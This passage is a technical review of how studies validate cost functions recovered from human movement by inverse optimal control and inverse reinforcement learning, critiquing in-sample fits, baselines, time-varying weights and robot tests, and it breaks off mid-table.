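If a method chooses weights to minimise a distance, a small distance on the same data mainly shows that the search worked. In *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions*, Oguz, Zhou and Wollherr (2018) recorded 15 people making 108 different reaches, from 12 starting postures to nine targets, and averaged each reach over the group. For each average reach, a bilevel search combined five costs to minimise the DTW distance between the predicted and recorded hand trajectories. Measured by the same DTW distance, the combined cost's predictions were significantly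 closer to the recordings than those of any single cost.

That result was almost guaranteed. A single cost is a composite with the other four weights set to zero, so unless the search failed, the best composite must be at least as close to the recording as the best single cost. The fit also had four free weights for each reach, or 432 in all.

Joint angles make a better test here because the search didn't use them directly. The composite was significantly better than four of the single costs, but not significantly better than joint jerk (p = 0.18). The difference from joint jerk became significant only when Oguz and colleagues left out the reaches to one target, which brought people's joints close to their limits.

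The same problem affects a study of walking, Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*. Ten people each walked to a table from ten positions, facing in four different directions at the start. For each of the 40 combinations, the researchers rescaled all ten walks to the same duration and averaged them. They measured the distance between this average path and the model's path as

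d = (1/N) · Σᵢ √( (x̄ᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + (ȳᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ), with N = 1,000 points,

where x̄ and ȳ are the average human coordinates. A second measure compared the direction of the pelvis. The method chose nine weights to minimise a combination of the two, and the researchers then reported the same measures for the same paths. The model was 7.7 cm from the average path and 0.38 radians (22°) from the average direction.

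An earlier model, with weights from another research group, had missed by about 20 cm. Those weights came from different walks, so some of the improvement may come just from fitting the weights to the new walks. Fitting the weights to some of the starting positions and predicting the rest would test this.

Rescaling the walks also removed information about how long they took. The cost function penalizes every second of walking, and the model predicts the walk's duration. But a predicted walk that takes twice as long as the person's can still have a distance of zero if it reaches each point at the same fraction of its total time.

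### What a good score has to beat

*Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019) uses different quantities to fit the weights and to score them. Three people each held one end of a jointed wooden object while a robot moved the other end. Each person completed 15 trials, in which they had to bring two of the object's joints back to given angles after a disturbance. The researchers fitted the weights by minimising an optimality residual, leaving out one trial at a time, and then calculated the RMSE of the predicted angles for the missing trial. The angles included four in the person's arm and four in the object.

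They also predicted each person's movements with the costs they had learned from the other two:

| Movements | Person's own cost | Other people's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.78° | 3.23° and 2.39° |
| Person 2 | 2.45° | 3.99° and 3.59° |
| Person 3 | 1.56° | 2.22° and 1.91° |

Each person's own cost function best predicted their movements, which suggests that the method found something specific to each person. But person 2's cost function predicted person 3's movements more accurately than it predicted person 2's. An error of 2° is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the movements are.

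The errors are also low partly because the researchers gave the model the measured angles at the start of each movement and 1.2 seconds later, and scored only the part in between. Any smooth curve between two correct endpoints is likely to be fairly close. Adding limits on the movement to the model reduced the error by about a fifth. A comparison with a simple curve between the same endpoints would have shown how much the learned cost contributed.

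The usual simple curve is minimum jerk, which Flash and Hogan proposed for hand movements in 1985. For a movement of duration D that starts and ends at rest, it predicts

x(t) = x₀ + (x_D − x₀)·(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), where τ = t/D.

The minimum-jerk model has no weights to fit, yet it produces the smooth, bell-shaped speed profile typical of reaching. Its peak speed is 1.875 times its mean speed, within the range of 1.8 to 2.1 that Berret and colleagues found in people. Matching this ratio therefore doesn't show that a learned cost function improves on the baseline. The symmetry of the profile is a harder test, because minimum jerk predicts that people speed up for half of the movement, whereas Berret and colleagues' participants did so for only 42% of it.

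A method and its baseline should have the same information when they are compared. Mainprice and colleagues also tested a statistical method that learned typical movements directly from the data, without a cost function. Its DTW scores for the hand were 19.1 at best, about twice those of the learned cost. But it had to infer the goal from the first part of each reach, while the planner received the final hand position in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the cost function.

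The choice of held-out trials also affects what the comparison tests. If they repeat the same reach from the same posture, the average of the training trials will predict them well without any cost function. Trials with new starting postures and targets test whether the cost explains how the movement changes, and trials with new people test whether they share the cost. Mainprice and colleagues took their 20 test motions from the same three pairs of participants as the training motions, so their comparison didn't test the cost on new people.

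### People's own variation as a yardstick

A person doesn't repeat a movement exactly, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose her joint angles vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2°. A model that predicts the average perfectly will have an RMSE of about 2° on new trials. Using one of her trials to predict another would give about 2.8° (2° × √2), because both trials contain random variation. A model with an error of 2.1° therefore has almost no room for improvement, while one with an error of 6° is missing something systematic.

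The limit is much lower if the researcher compares the prediction with an average of several trials. The average of 20 independent trials has a random error of only about 0.45° (2° ÷ √20), so a model that misses it by 2° is clearly wrong, even though single trials vary by that much.

In the walking study, Maroger and colleagues point out that individual walks were 10.7 cm from the average path, while the model's path was 7.7 cm from it, and conclude that the model describes average behaviour well. However, if ten people vary independently around a common path, their average should be only about 3.6 cm from it. The model's error is about twice that, even though the researchers fitted it to these averages. Each person also walked each route only once, so the 10.7 cm includes differences between people and can't show how much one person varies.

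The average of several human trajectories can be one that nobody follows. For example, if half of a group walks around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the obstacle.

Researchers can also check whether a model predicts the variation between repetitions, as well as the average. *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control* (2023) explains that models without noise describe a planned movement, while models with noise and sensory feedback can also explain why repetitions differ. Karg, Stoll and Rothfuß (2022), in *Validation of Stochastic Optimal Control Models for Goal-Directed Human Movements*, compared three models on human steering in a simplified driving task: one without noise, one with constant noise and one that added signal-dependent noise. The model with signal-dependent noise described even the average steering significantly better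 than the other two.

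## Do different methods recover the same cost from the same human movements?

So far they have not. Three research groups have analysed one set of recorded reaches, and each came to a different conclusion about what people minimise. Berret and colleagues, who made the recordings, found a mixture of mechanical energy and joint acceleration. Mehrdad and colleagues found mainly joint acceleration, with weights that change during the reach. Dahmani and colleagues found mainly the distance between the hand and the target. But the groups also used different features, samples of the recordings and measures of fit, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong.

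### Why the target was a bar

Each of Berret's 20 participants reached for the 2.5-metre-tall vertical bar 20 times from each of the five starting postures (P1 to P5), for a total of 2,000 reaches. Two small sticks kept the wrist straight. A typical reach lasted about 0.7 seconds, and the hand travelled between 30 and 70 cm.

When the target is a point, every candidate cost predicts a movement that starts from the right posture and ends with the hand in the right place. Many costs then predict a nearly straight path with a bell-shaped speed profile, and their predictions can differ by less than one person's movements vary. When the target is a bar, a cost also has to predict how high the hand will end up. Minimising hand jerk moves the hand to the bar along the shortest line. Minimising joint acceleration moves the arm to the posture on the bar that needs the smallest change in joint angles,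 and minimising squared torque uses gravity as much as possible. In simulations by Berret and colleagues, hand jerk and torque change gave similar paths to a point but clearly different paths to a bar.

The real reaches then ruled out several costs. From P2 and P3, people's hands followed paths that bent slightly upward.

| Cost | Average error in the height reached | Predicted path from P2 and P3 |
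|---|---|---|
| Joint acceleration or joint jerk | 5 cm | bends strongly downward |
| Mechanical energy | 11 cm | bends too far upward |
| Energy and joint acceleration, weighted 10 to 1 | 8 cm | about right |
| Neural effort | 23 cm | bends downward |

Joint acceleration alone predicts the height best, so the main reason to include energy in the cost is the shape of the path. When Berret and colleagues fitted only the reaches from P2 and P3, they could not reproduce the upward bend without energy.

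A free end point doesn't separate the cost on joint acceleration from the cost on joint jerk, because both predict that the shoulder and elbow turn in a fixed proportion. Berret and colleagues therefore treat them as a single preference for joint smoothness.

Berret and colleagues averaged each person's reaches from each posture and looked for one set of eight weights that fit all five averages. For 15 of the 20 people, the result was clearly a mixture of energy and joint acceleration. The two people with no weight on energy were also the two whose end points varied most from trial to trial. Their fits were unsurprisingly among the worst, since an average path describes such people poorly.

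The researchers then applied the 10-to-1 mixture to everyone. The mixture had only one adjustable ratio for 2,000 reaches, so it was unlikely to fit by chance, although the researchers had chosen that ratio using the same reaches.

### Different features, different answers

| Study | People | Weights | Largest terms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berret and colleagues, 2011 | 20 | 8, fixed, one set per person | energy and joint acceleration | 1.7 to 6.5 cm |
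| Mehrdad and colleagues, 2025 | 1, and 1 more for testing | 7 fixed, or 7 in each of 6 or 8 sections | joint acceleration | on held-out reaches, 10.9° with fixed weights and 7.0° with 8 sections |
| Mehrdad and colleagues, 2026 | 15 | 7 for every two samples | joint acceleration, then torque change | 9.6° to 12.5° |
| Dahmani and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 7, fixed, one set per reach | distance to the bar, in four of five reaches | about 4°, but 8.7° from P5 |

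The errors in the last column are not directly comparable. Berret and colleagues scored the hand's path and its curvature, in centimetres. The 2026 paper by Mehrdad and colleagues reports a 15.4° error for Berret's fixed weights, which is hard to reconcile with a few centimetres. If the hand is 60 cm from the shoulder, a 15° error at the shoulder alone moves it by about 16 cm. Timing could explain part of the gap, because a path error does not include it. Berret and colleagues did not choose their weights to match joint angles, so the 15.4° is a weak baseline for methods that do.

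Joint acceleration and squared joint torque are the only features on all three groups' lists. Only Berret's list includes hand jerk, joint jerk and neural effort. Dahmani and colleagues used squared power instead of mechanical energy and added the distance to the bar. Their method couldn't recover a mechanical energy cost, so their result can't contradict Berret's finding about energy.

The distance feature adds up the squared horizontal distance between hand and bar at every instant, so it favours reaching the bar early. It describes the task, whereas all of Berret's features describe costs to the body. A person could easily want both to reach the bar soon and to save energy.

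A large weight on distance may also come from its units. Suppose a joint turns through 60° in 0.7 seconds while the hand covers the last 30 cm to the bar, both with a minimum-jerk profile. In metres, radians and seconds, the squared joint acceleration adds up to about 55 and the squared distance to about 0.025. Distance would need a weight about 2,200 times as large to contribute equally to the cost. Unless the researchers rescaled the features first, the feature with the largest weight may not contribute the most.

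Dahmani and colleagues also made the one comparison in which only the algorithm changed. They fitted five of Berret's reaches, one from each posture, once with a bilevel method and once with their own. Both methods gave the distance to the bar the largest weight in every reach except the one from P1, for which the researchers suspect that several weightings are local minima. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly because they use different features, though five reaches are very few. The paper's average errors, 4.2° for the new method and 4.4° for the bilevel one, appear to leave out P5, which would raise them to about 5.1° and 7.5°.

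### The dispute about energy

Mehrdad and colleagues included energy among their candidate costs but found little sign of it. In their 2026 paper, they suggest two reasons why Berret and colleagues found so much evidence for it. One is that Berret's group fixed the weight on joint acceleration at one and adjusted the other seven, which might have constrained the result. But if the true weight on joint acceleration isn't zero, fixing it only sets the scale and leaves every ratio between the weights possible. Fixing the weight could have affected where the search stopped, but it is unlikely to have produced a preference for energy in 15 people.

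The other reason is that, with errors as large as 15.4°, many combinations of costs would fit equally badly. That would be a serious objection if the joint-angle error were the only evidence, but it doesn't address the upward bend in the path, which joint acceleration failed to predict.

Letting the weight on joint acceleration vary over time can't produce that bend either. For an arm with two joints, the cost is

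∫ w(t)·(q̈₁² + q̈₂²) dt,

where q̈₁ and q̈₂ are the accelerations of the shoulder and elbow. Suppose the two joints have to turn through d₁ and d₂. The cheapest way is for both to follow the same time course, each scaled to its own distance, and the total is then K·(d₁² + d₂²). The number K depends on w(t) but not on where the hand ends up. The best end point is therefore always the one with the smallest d₁² + d₂², and the joints always turn in the same proportion on the way there. Changing w(t) changes when the hand reaches each point of its path, but not the path itself.

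So a time-varying acceleration cost predicts the same downward bend from P2 and P3 as the fixed one, as long as the arm stays within its joint limits. Either the smaller terms in Mehrdad's cost, such as torque change, bend the path upward, or the predicted paths have the wrong shape. Comparing the curvature of the predicted and recorded hand paths would show which is true, but a low joint-angle error doesn't.

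### Do the weights change, or is the model more flexible?

Time-varying weights give the fit many more numbers to adjust. In 2025, Mehrdad and colleagues used 7, 42 or 56 weights for each posture, depending on whether they divided the reach into one, six or eight sections. In 2026, they used a new set of seven weights for every two samples. At the 100 samples per second that Berret and colleagues recorded, a 0.7-second reach would have 35 sections and 245 weights, but only 140 recorded joint angles.

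As an extreme case of such freedom, suppose the only feature is the squared speed of one joint, with a separate weight for each instant, and the joint has to cover a given distance in a given time. The best speed at each instant is then proportional to one divided by the weight. We can reproduce any movement that never stops or turns back by setting each weight to one divided by the recorded speed, so we learn nothing about the person from the perfect fit.

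Time-varying weights can also stand in for a missing feature. Suppose a person turns one joint from rest to rest and minimises squared jerk, with a weight that never changes. If τ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the acceleration is proportional to

τ·(1 − τ)·(1 − 2τ).

A researcher who has no jerk feature fits squared acceleration with a time-varying weight w(τ). For that cost, a movement is optimal if w(τ) times the acceleration is a straight-line function of time. This is exactly the case when

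w(τ) = c / (τ·(1 − τ)), for any positive c.

The fit is perfect, but the recovered weight on acceleration is lowest in the middle of the movement and 2.8 times as high a tenth of the way in from either end. The researcher would conclude that the person cares more about acceleration at the start and end, though the person's priorities never changed.

In both papers, Mehrdad and colleagues found this kind of pattern, with a higher weight on joint acceleration near the start and end. They explain it as a smooth start and a careful stop. That may be right, but neither paper's feature list includes jerk, so a fixed preference for low jerk could produce much the same result. Repeating the fit with jerk included would help distinguish the two explanations.

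The reaches that the researchers kept out of the 2025 fit provide some evidence in favour of varying weights:

| Sections | Weights per posture | Training reaches | Same person's other reaches | Second person's reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

Most of the improvement carries over to new reaches and to a second person, so the extra weights did more than fit the noise in ten recordings. Going from six sections to eight helped with the first person but not with the second, although the difference is small compared with the variation between postures.

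But the held-out reaches all started from the same postures as the training reaches, and each posture had its own weights, so the average training reach might have predicted them just as well. The comparison doesn't include that baseline. The improvement was also uneven. On the first person's held-out reaches, eight sections cut the error from 18.1° to 9.3° for P5, but only from 3.0° to 2.8° for P4.

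### One cost for everyone

Mehrdad and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this problem by fitting one set of time-varying weights to several postures, and then to several people. They compared separate weights for each person and posture, one set per person, and one set for all 15 people.

They report that the shared cost reduced the error by 27.65% compared with Berret's fixed weights. However, the summary rows behind this figure contain a mistake. For both the per-person and the shared weights, the row for all postures gives errors of 11.99° at the shoulder, 10.36° at the elbow and 11.17° on average. These are the same three numbers that the paper gives for P5 alone with separate weights for each person and posture. They also don't match the rows above them:

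| Starting posture | Separate weights per person and posture | One set per person | One set for everyone | Berret's fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8.5° | 9.1° | 7.8° | 16.2° |
| P2 | 7.5° | 11.2° | 11.2° | 12.0° |
| P3 | 12.1° | 17.4° | 18.0° | 20.2° |
| P4 | 9.4° | 11.3° | 10.9° | 14.6° |
| P5 | 11.2° | 13.6° | 14.8° | 15.5° |
| Average of the rows | 9.7° | 12.5° | 12.5° | 15.7° |
| Summary row in the paper | 9.6° | 11.2° | 11.2° | 15.4° |

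The shared cost averages about 12.5° across the posture rows, a reduction of about a fifth. More than half of that reduction comes from P1. At the shoulder, the shared cost did no better than Berret's weights from P2, P3 or P5.

Even the smaller reduction can't be credited to the varying weights alone, because the comparison with Berret's cost also changes the features, the algorithm and the quantity being matched. The 2025 study had already reached 10.9° on held-out reaches with a single fixed set of weights for each posture, though for only one person. The missing comparison is with a single fixed set of seven weights, fitted by the same algorithm to the same 15 people.

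The paper describes no separate set of test reaches. The shared cost was fitted to 75 of the 1,500 reaches, one from each of the 15 people in each of the five postures. One comparison covers all the recordings, so most of its reaches were new to the model, and overfitting to individual reaches is probably not the main problem. But because every person and posture contributed to the fit, the 2026 results don't show how well the shared cost would predict a new person or posture.

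The shared weights predicted people's reaches as well as each person's own weights did. People may share one cost, as the researchers believe, or five reaches per person may be too few to estimate so many individual weights. Each individual fit could have settled on the shared weights, so with a perfect search and enough data the individual fits should have been at least as good for every posture, but they were 1.3° worse for reaches from P1.

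### Changing goals in a jump

Changing weights are more plausible when the movement has distinct stages. In *Human Motion Segmentation using Cost Weights Recovered from Inverse Optimal Control*, Lin, Bonnet and colleagues estimated the weights within a window sliding along a recording, then used changes in the weights to divide the movement into parts.

Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, recorded nearly 800 standing long jumps by 22 people, who tried to land on a mat placed at 55%, 70% or 85% of their maximum distance. Using an optimality-residual method, they estimated the feature weights within a sliding window of 0.2 seconds. They started with 40 candidate features and kept 17, after initial tests gave several of the others a weight of zero.

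During take-off, the largest weights were on the height of the body's centre of mass and on its forward speed relative to the toes. In flight, the forward speed of the toes had the largest weight, and after landing the height of the centre of mass became important again. Once a jumper is in the air, no joint movement can change the path of the centre of mass, so the lower weight on it during flight may reflect the mechanics of jumping rather than a change in the jumper's goals.

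Westermann and colleagues also had a measure of success that the reaching studies lack, because the experimenter graded every landing. The weight on the height of the centre of mass at take-off differed significantly between perfect jumps and jumps that went too far, but not between perfect jumps and jumps that fell short. At landing, the weight did not differ significantly between experts and novices (p = 0.10). Even the significant difference could arise if the jumper was not pursuing the goals that the weights represent, because the weights are computed from the recorded motion, which also determines where the jumper lands.

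The results also depended heavily on how the researchers scaled the features. They divided each feature by its range during the flight phase. When they used its range during take-off, landing or the whole jump, a single feature typically dominated and most of the others contributed almost nothing. The choice of range could therefore greatly change what jumpers appear to care about.

### Can any weighting reproduce the movement?

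If a cost fits badly, either the search missed the best weights or the features can't produce the movement at all. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* proposes a way to find out. It considers every movement that is optimal under some weighting of the features, and measures how far the recorded movement is from the closest of them:

d = the minimum of ‖y − x‖, where x minimises w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ for some weights.

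Here y is the recorded movement, the f are the features, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

A quick check shows whether d is exactly zero, which happens only if the recorded movement is optimal for some weights. Substituting y into the KKT conditions leaves equations and inequalities that are linear in the weights and multipliers. This is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly and reliably. If the features and the set of allowed movements are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped features and a region without dents or holes), any solution gives weights under which the recording is the best movement. If there is no solution, no weights make the recording optimal.

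For example, describe a reach by two numbers: the height h at which the hand touches the bar and the upward bend b of its path, both in centimetres. Take two features:

f₁ = ½·(h² + b²) and f₂ = ½·((h − 10)² + b²).

The recorded reach has a height of 4 and a bend of 3. The features' gradients there are (4, 3) and (−6, 3), so the weights would have to satisfy

4w₁ − 6w₂ = 0, 3w₁ + 3w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1.

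The last two equations contradict each other. Every mixture of these features predicts a straight path, and the closest prediction, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, has a height of 4 and no bend. The distance d is therefore 3 cm, and no other weights could reduce it.

Real recordings almost always fail the check, so the researcher needs to know how large d is. Calculating d is difficult because the unknown weights multiply the unknown movement, but the researcher can find upper and lower bounds for it.

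A researcher can easily get an upper bound on the distance from the recording to the closest optimal movement by solving the forward problem for any set of weights and measuring how far the result is from the recording. The closest optimal movement can't be farther away than that. A bilevel search lowers the bound by trying better weights.

For a lower bound, the method replaces every product of two unknowns with a new unknown and keeps only some of the conditions that the products must satisfy. One such condition is that the product of two different weights can't exceed ¼ if all the weights add up to one. The simplified problem allows every solution of the original problem and some impossible ones. Its smallest distance is therefore never larger than the original problem's, and a computer can find it reliably. If the new unknowns in the solution equal the products they replaced, the bound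 is exact.

One test used five quadratic features and 100 noisy copies of a point with two coordinates. A bilevel search found an average distance of 4.09 between the predictions and the data, which matched the true value from an exhaustive search. The average lower bound on this distance was 3.78. An optimality-residual method chose weights whose predictions were 6.98 away on average, so a researcher who relied on it would think the features were about 70% worse than they are.

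A large lower bound on the error rejects the whole set of features. A large error from an ordinary fit can't do that, because other weights for the same features might fit better. The 8.7° error that Dahmani and colleagues found from P5, for instance, is only an upper bound on the smallest error their seven features could give. The lower-bound method can't yet be relied on for a real arm, because it needs quadratic features and linear constraints, while an arm's equations of motion are nonlinear, and the paper tests it only on small artificial examples. For now, researchers can restart the search from many sets of weights, which makes a missed solution less likely but doesn't rule one out.

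A small distance doesn't show that the features are correct. In the example with height and bend, suppose the researcher adds a third feature that is lowest at a height of 4 and a bend of 6. Weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 reproduce the recorded reach exactly. If the third feature is instead lowest at a bend of 12, weights of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25 also reproduce it exactly. Both combinations of features and weights have a distance of zero, but they imply different things about what the person prefers and how much it matters to her.

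Adding features can never increase the distance. Letting the weights vary over time has the same effect as adding features, because each section of the movement gets its own copy of every feature. If squared speed has a separate weight at every instant, the distance is zero for any single-joint movement that keeps going forward. Every such movement would pass the test, so passing would not be evidence for that feature set.

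## What does a physical robot add to the evidence?

Researchers who disagree about what people minimise could run their recovered costs on a robot. They can weigh the robot's arm and read its motor commands, and the robot either completes a task or fails. But its body isn't a human one, and "validated on a real robot" can refer to any of three procedures, which test different things:

| Procedure | Source of the robot's motion | What the researcher reports |
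|---|---|---|
| Robot replay | a recorded human motion | the score that the recovered reward gives the motion |
| Optimising the reward | the forward problem, solved for the robot's body | whether the robot can perform the motion, or how human it looks |
| Training a policy | trial and error, guided by the recovered reward | how often the robot completes the task |

### Replaying a human motion

Robot replay has four steps:

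1. Record a person's motion.
2. Convert it into robot commands, such as joint angles that take the gripper along the path of the hand.
3. Run the commands and record what happens.
4. Score the recording with the recovered reward, and compare it with other motions the robot could have made.

If the human motion scores best, the reward is consistent with the demonstration on the robot's body. If it doesn't, the reward may be wrong, but converting the motion for the robot may also have distorted it, or the robot's body may have changed how the motion scores.

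Suppose a person choosing between two ways to reach for a cup gives smoothness and effort equal weight. The robot's arm is twice as heavy as hers, so the same motion takes twice the torque and four times the squared torque.

| Motion | Smoothness cost | Effort, human arm | Total, human arm | Effort, robot arm | Total, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

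The person chooses B, which scores higher than A when she performs it. On the robot, A scores higher, so a researcher who replays B there may reject the recovered reward even though it is exactly right.

The replay test can just as easily accept a wrong cost. A cost that ignores effort gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 1 on both bodies, so it passes even though the person cares about effort. If smoothness has a weight of 1 and effort a weight of w, B has the lower total on the human arm when w is below 2, but on the robot only when w is below 0.5. The true weight is 1, so this replay would accept only weights that are too low.

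### Does the reward rise during a replay?

One way round the mismatch is to score the object instead of the arm, since a mug can follow the same path in a hand or a gripper. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GenFlowRL*, use a reward of this kind. Their software tracks points on an object through a video and calculates how far the object has moved and turned since the first frame. It then compares this movement, m, with the movement in a reference video:

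R(t) = 1 − min(1, (m_robot(t) − m_reference(t))² / C)

C sets the tolerance. A perfect match scores 1 and a large mismatch scores 0.

The researchers recorded human hands demonstrating each of four tasks five times: moving a mug, pouring, folding cloth, and pivoting an object upright against a wall. An xArm7 robot arm then ran scripted motions aligned with the demonstrations, without reacting to what happened. They compared the object's movement in the human and robot videos. They report that the reward rose steadily during the runs, and conclude that human demonstrations could guide a robot's training.

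It's hard to say what the rise means. In the first frame, the object hasn't moved in either video, so the formula gives every run a starting score of 1, the maximum. A curve that keeps rising must show something else, such as the running total of the scores. But a running total of numbers between 0 and 1 never falls, even if the robot drops the mug.

The design also makes a high score likely, because the researchers aligned the robot's motions with the same demonstrations that served as the reference. A high score shows that the tracking works for both hands and grippers and that the robot can move the objects much as people do, but not which parts of the movement mattered to the person. For example, if she took an accidental detour, repeating it would raise the robot's score.

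The comparison also leaves out speed. The software sampled the human videos five times a second and the robot videos 2.5 times a second, then matched them step by step, so a robot that took twice as long as the person could get a perfect score.

Other methods build the rise into the reward during training. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, add a term that encourages the cost to fall steadily along each demonstration, on the grounds that people usually keep making progress towards a goal. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, train a neural network f to estimate how close each state s is to the goal. For step t of a demonstration that ends at step T, the target is

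f(s_t) = δ^(T − t),

where δ is a number below one. If δ is 0.95, the target is 0.36 twenty steps before the end, 0.60 ten steps before the end, and 1 at the end. A rising curve on the training demonstrations then shows only that the training worked. New demonstrations are a better test, but still a weak one, because a reward that merely counted seconds would also rise along every recording.

To find out whether a reward penalises failure, researchers have to score failures too. Suppose a reward for pouring gives ten successful replays between 8 and 9 points each. A run that pours everything beside the cup might also get 8.5, and a researcher who replays only successful demonstrations would never discover this. The most informative failures differ only slightly from the successes, for instance the same arm motion with the cup moved 5 cm to one side.

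In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) did include unwanted motions. They learned a reward with maximum-entropy IRL and used a language model to extend it to new objects. The language model first infers the purpose of the demonstrations, such as packing art supplies, by contrasting them with the unwanted motions. It then identifies which new objects serve that purpose. If modelling clay serves it, the reward treats the clay like the paintbrush in the training data.

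The researchers ran the physical test with a Franka arm on two tasks, packing art supplies and storing valuables. They repeatedly drew sets of four motions the arm could carry out, each with a different new object, and used the maximum-entropy formula to convert the rewards into probabilities.

A reward that scores all four motions equally would give each a probability of 25%. The learned reward favoured the clay and the iPhone, as the researchers intended, whereas methods that compared objects by appearance or wording made mistakes. The order of the four motions matters more than their exact probabilities, which depend on the scale of the reward. For example, rewards of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give the first motion a probability of 71%, and doubling the rewards raises it to 95%.

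This is better evidence than a rising curve, because the reward could have favoured the wrong motion. The researchers also knew which purposes the demonstrations were meant to express. But the unwanted motions involved the wrong object, and the language model had already sorted the objects by relevance. The test doesn't show whether the reward would penalise a robot that chose the clay and then dropped it. The ranking is also calculated on candidate motions, so it doesn't depend on how the arm performs.

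### Optimising the recovered reward for the robot

In this procedure, the researcher infers a cost function from human motion, replaces the human body model with a model of the robot, solves the forward problem again and runs the resulting motion on the robot. If the robot can perform the motion, the cost function leads to feasible behaviour on that body. The motion doesn't have to look like the person's. In the example above, the correct cost function makes the robot choose A, while the one that ignores effort makes it copy the person.

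In research on walking, many steps can separate an inferred cost function from a physical robot. Clever and Mombaur (2016), in *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for the Transfer of Human Walking Motions*, used the example of crossing irregular stepping stones. They represented people and robots with the same simplified model, which has no knees and has legs that change length, with springs and dampers. After inferring a cost function from human recordings, they solved the forward problem for two humanoid robots, iCub and HRP-2. The solutions specified the paths of the centre of mass and feet, the orientation of the torso and the timing of each step, but they had not yet run the motions on the real robots.

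In *Humanoid gait generation in complex environments based on template models*, Clever, Hu and Mombaur (2018) completed the process for iCub by converting the plan into joint angles, first in a simulator and then on the real robot. Mombaur (2010) had already reported running optimised walking paths on HRP-2, but that work solved the forward problem and did not test a cost recovered from people.

If a robot walks in such a test, the plan is feasible, but many other cost functions could also produce feasible steps. If it falls, the cause could be the cost function, the model without knees, the conversion into joint angles or the robot's control system.

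The researcher may also have changed the cost when transferring it to the robot. Hoogerwerf (2018) reports in *Inverse Optimal Control for robot arm motions* that Clever's group accounted for the difference between bodies by carefully scaling the weights for the particular robot. This is reasonable if effort should count relative to what is normal for a body. In the example, dividing the effort weight by four gives totals of 4 for A and 3 for B, so the robot chooses B, as the person did. But if a researcher adjusts the scaling until the robot moves like a human, its human-like motion is no longer evidence for the cost.

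Hoogerwerf avoided the scaling by using the robot's body in the inference itself. The robot was YuMi, an industrial robot with two seven-joint arms. Two depth cameras recorded four human arm motions, and a bilevel search looked for the weights that would make YuMi's arm move most like the person's. Hoogerwerf then repeated the search with a model of a human arm. The results for one of the recorded motions, with the weight on time set to one, were:

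| Feature | Weight, YuMi model | Weight, human model | Share of cost, YuMi model | Share of cost, human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 1 | 63% | 25% |
| Energy | 0 | 1.2 | 0% | 33% |
| Joint speed, weighted by inertia | 1.1 | 5.8 | 17% | 35% |
| Hand acceleration | 0.7 | 0.5 | 20% | 6% |

The same recording therefore suggests that the person either ignores energy or cares about it a great deal, depending on the model. Hoogerwerf attributes the higher weights in the human model partly to the lower mass of a human arm, but mass alone can't explain the difference. If the arms differed only by a common factor in mass, the energy and joint-speed features would change by that factor, and so would their weights. Instead, the joint-speed weight is about five times as high in the human model, while the energy weight rises from zero to 1.2.

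The search itself may explain much of the difference. Hoogerwerf found that it often got stuck in local minima, so the final searches started from weights based on earlier runs. In the order of the table, these were 1, 0.02, 1 and 0.7 for YuMi, and the equivalent of 1, 3, 6 and 0.5 for the human arm. The final weights are close to those starting values, except for energy in the human model.

For the physical test, Hoogerwerf chose the YuMi weights that worked best across the four recordings and used them to plan motions to new targets. Hoogerwerf, Bharatheesha and Clever (2021) report in *IOC based trajectory generation to increase human acceptance of robot motions* that ten people then rated 12 robot motions. The robot made three motions for each of four pairs of start and end positions, one planned with the recovered cost and one with each of two standard planners. One standard planner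 moves the gripper in a straight line, and the other turns every joint steadily from its first angle to its last.

On a five-point scale of how natural and elegant the motions looked, the recovered cost averaged 4.48, the joint planner 4.20 and the straight-line planner about 3.4. Hoogerwerf reports that the recovered cost was significantly better than the joint planner, but the test treated 80 ratings from ten people as independent. One person's ratings tend to be alike, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. Participants did not feel significantly safer with the recovered cost than with the joint planner.

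The ratings measure whether people like working next to the robot, which is what matters to a manufacturer. They are weak evidence about the reward function of the person whose arm the cameras recorded, because the joint planner uses no human data and still scored 4.20. To find out whether the recovered weights matter, the researchers would also have to run other weights through the same optimiser, such as weights that penalise only jerk, and ask people to rate those motions.

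### Training a policy and counting successes

The researcher can also let a robot learn from the recovered reward. The robot tries the task repeatedly, and a program scores each attempt with the reward and adjusts the policy. After training, the researcher counts how often the final policy succeeds. A high success rate shows that the reward was good enough to guide learning on that task. A low rate may result from a poor reward, an unsuitable learning algorithm or too little practice.

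Finn and colleagues did this in 2016 with a PR2, a research robot. The robot had to put a plate gently into a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. For each task, people guided the robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations. The recordings therefore showed the robot's own body, which avoids the mismatch in the example with A and B.

The method alternates between updating the cost and updating the policy. The robot runs its current policy, the program adjusts a neural-network cost so that the demonstrations become likely compared with the robot's attempts, and the policy then improves under the new cost. The researchers tested the final policy directly and also trained new policies on the final cost. They compared the method with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that doesn't adapt its samples in this way.

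| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Policy trained together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

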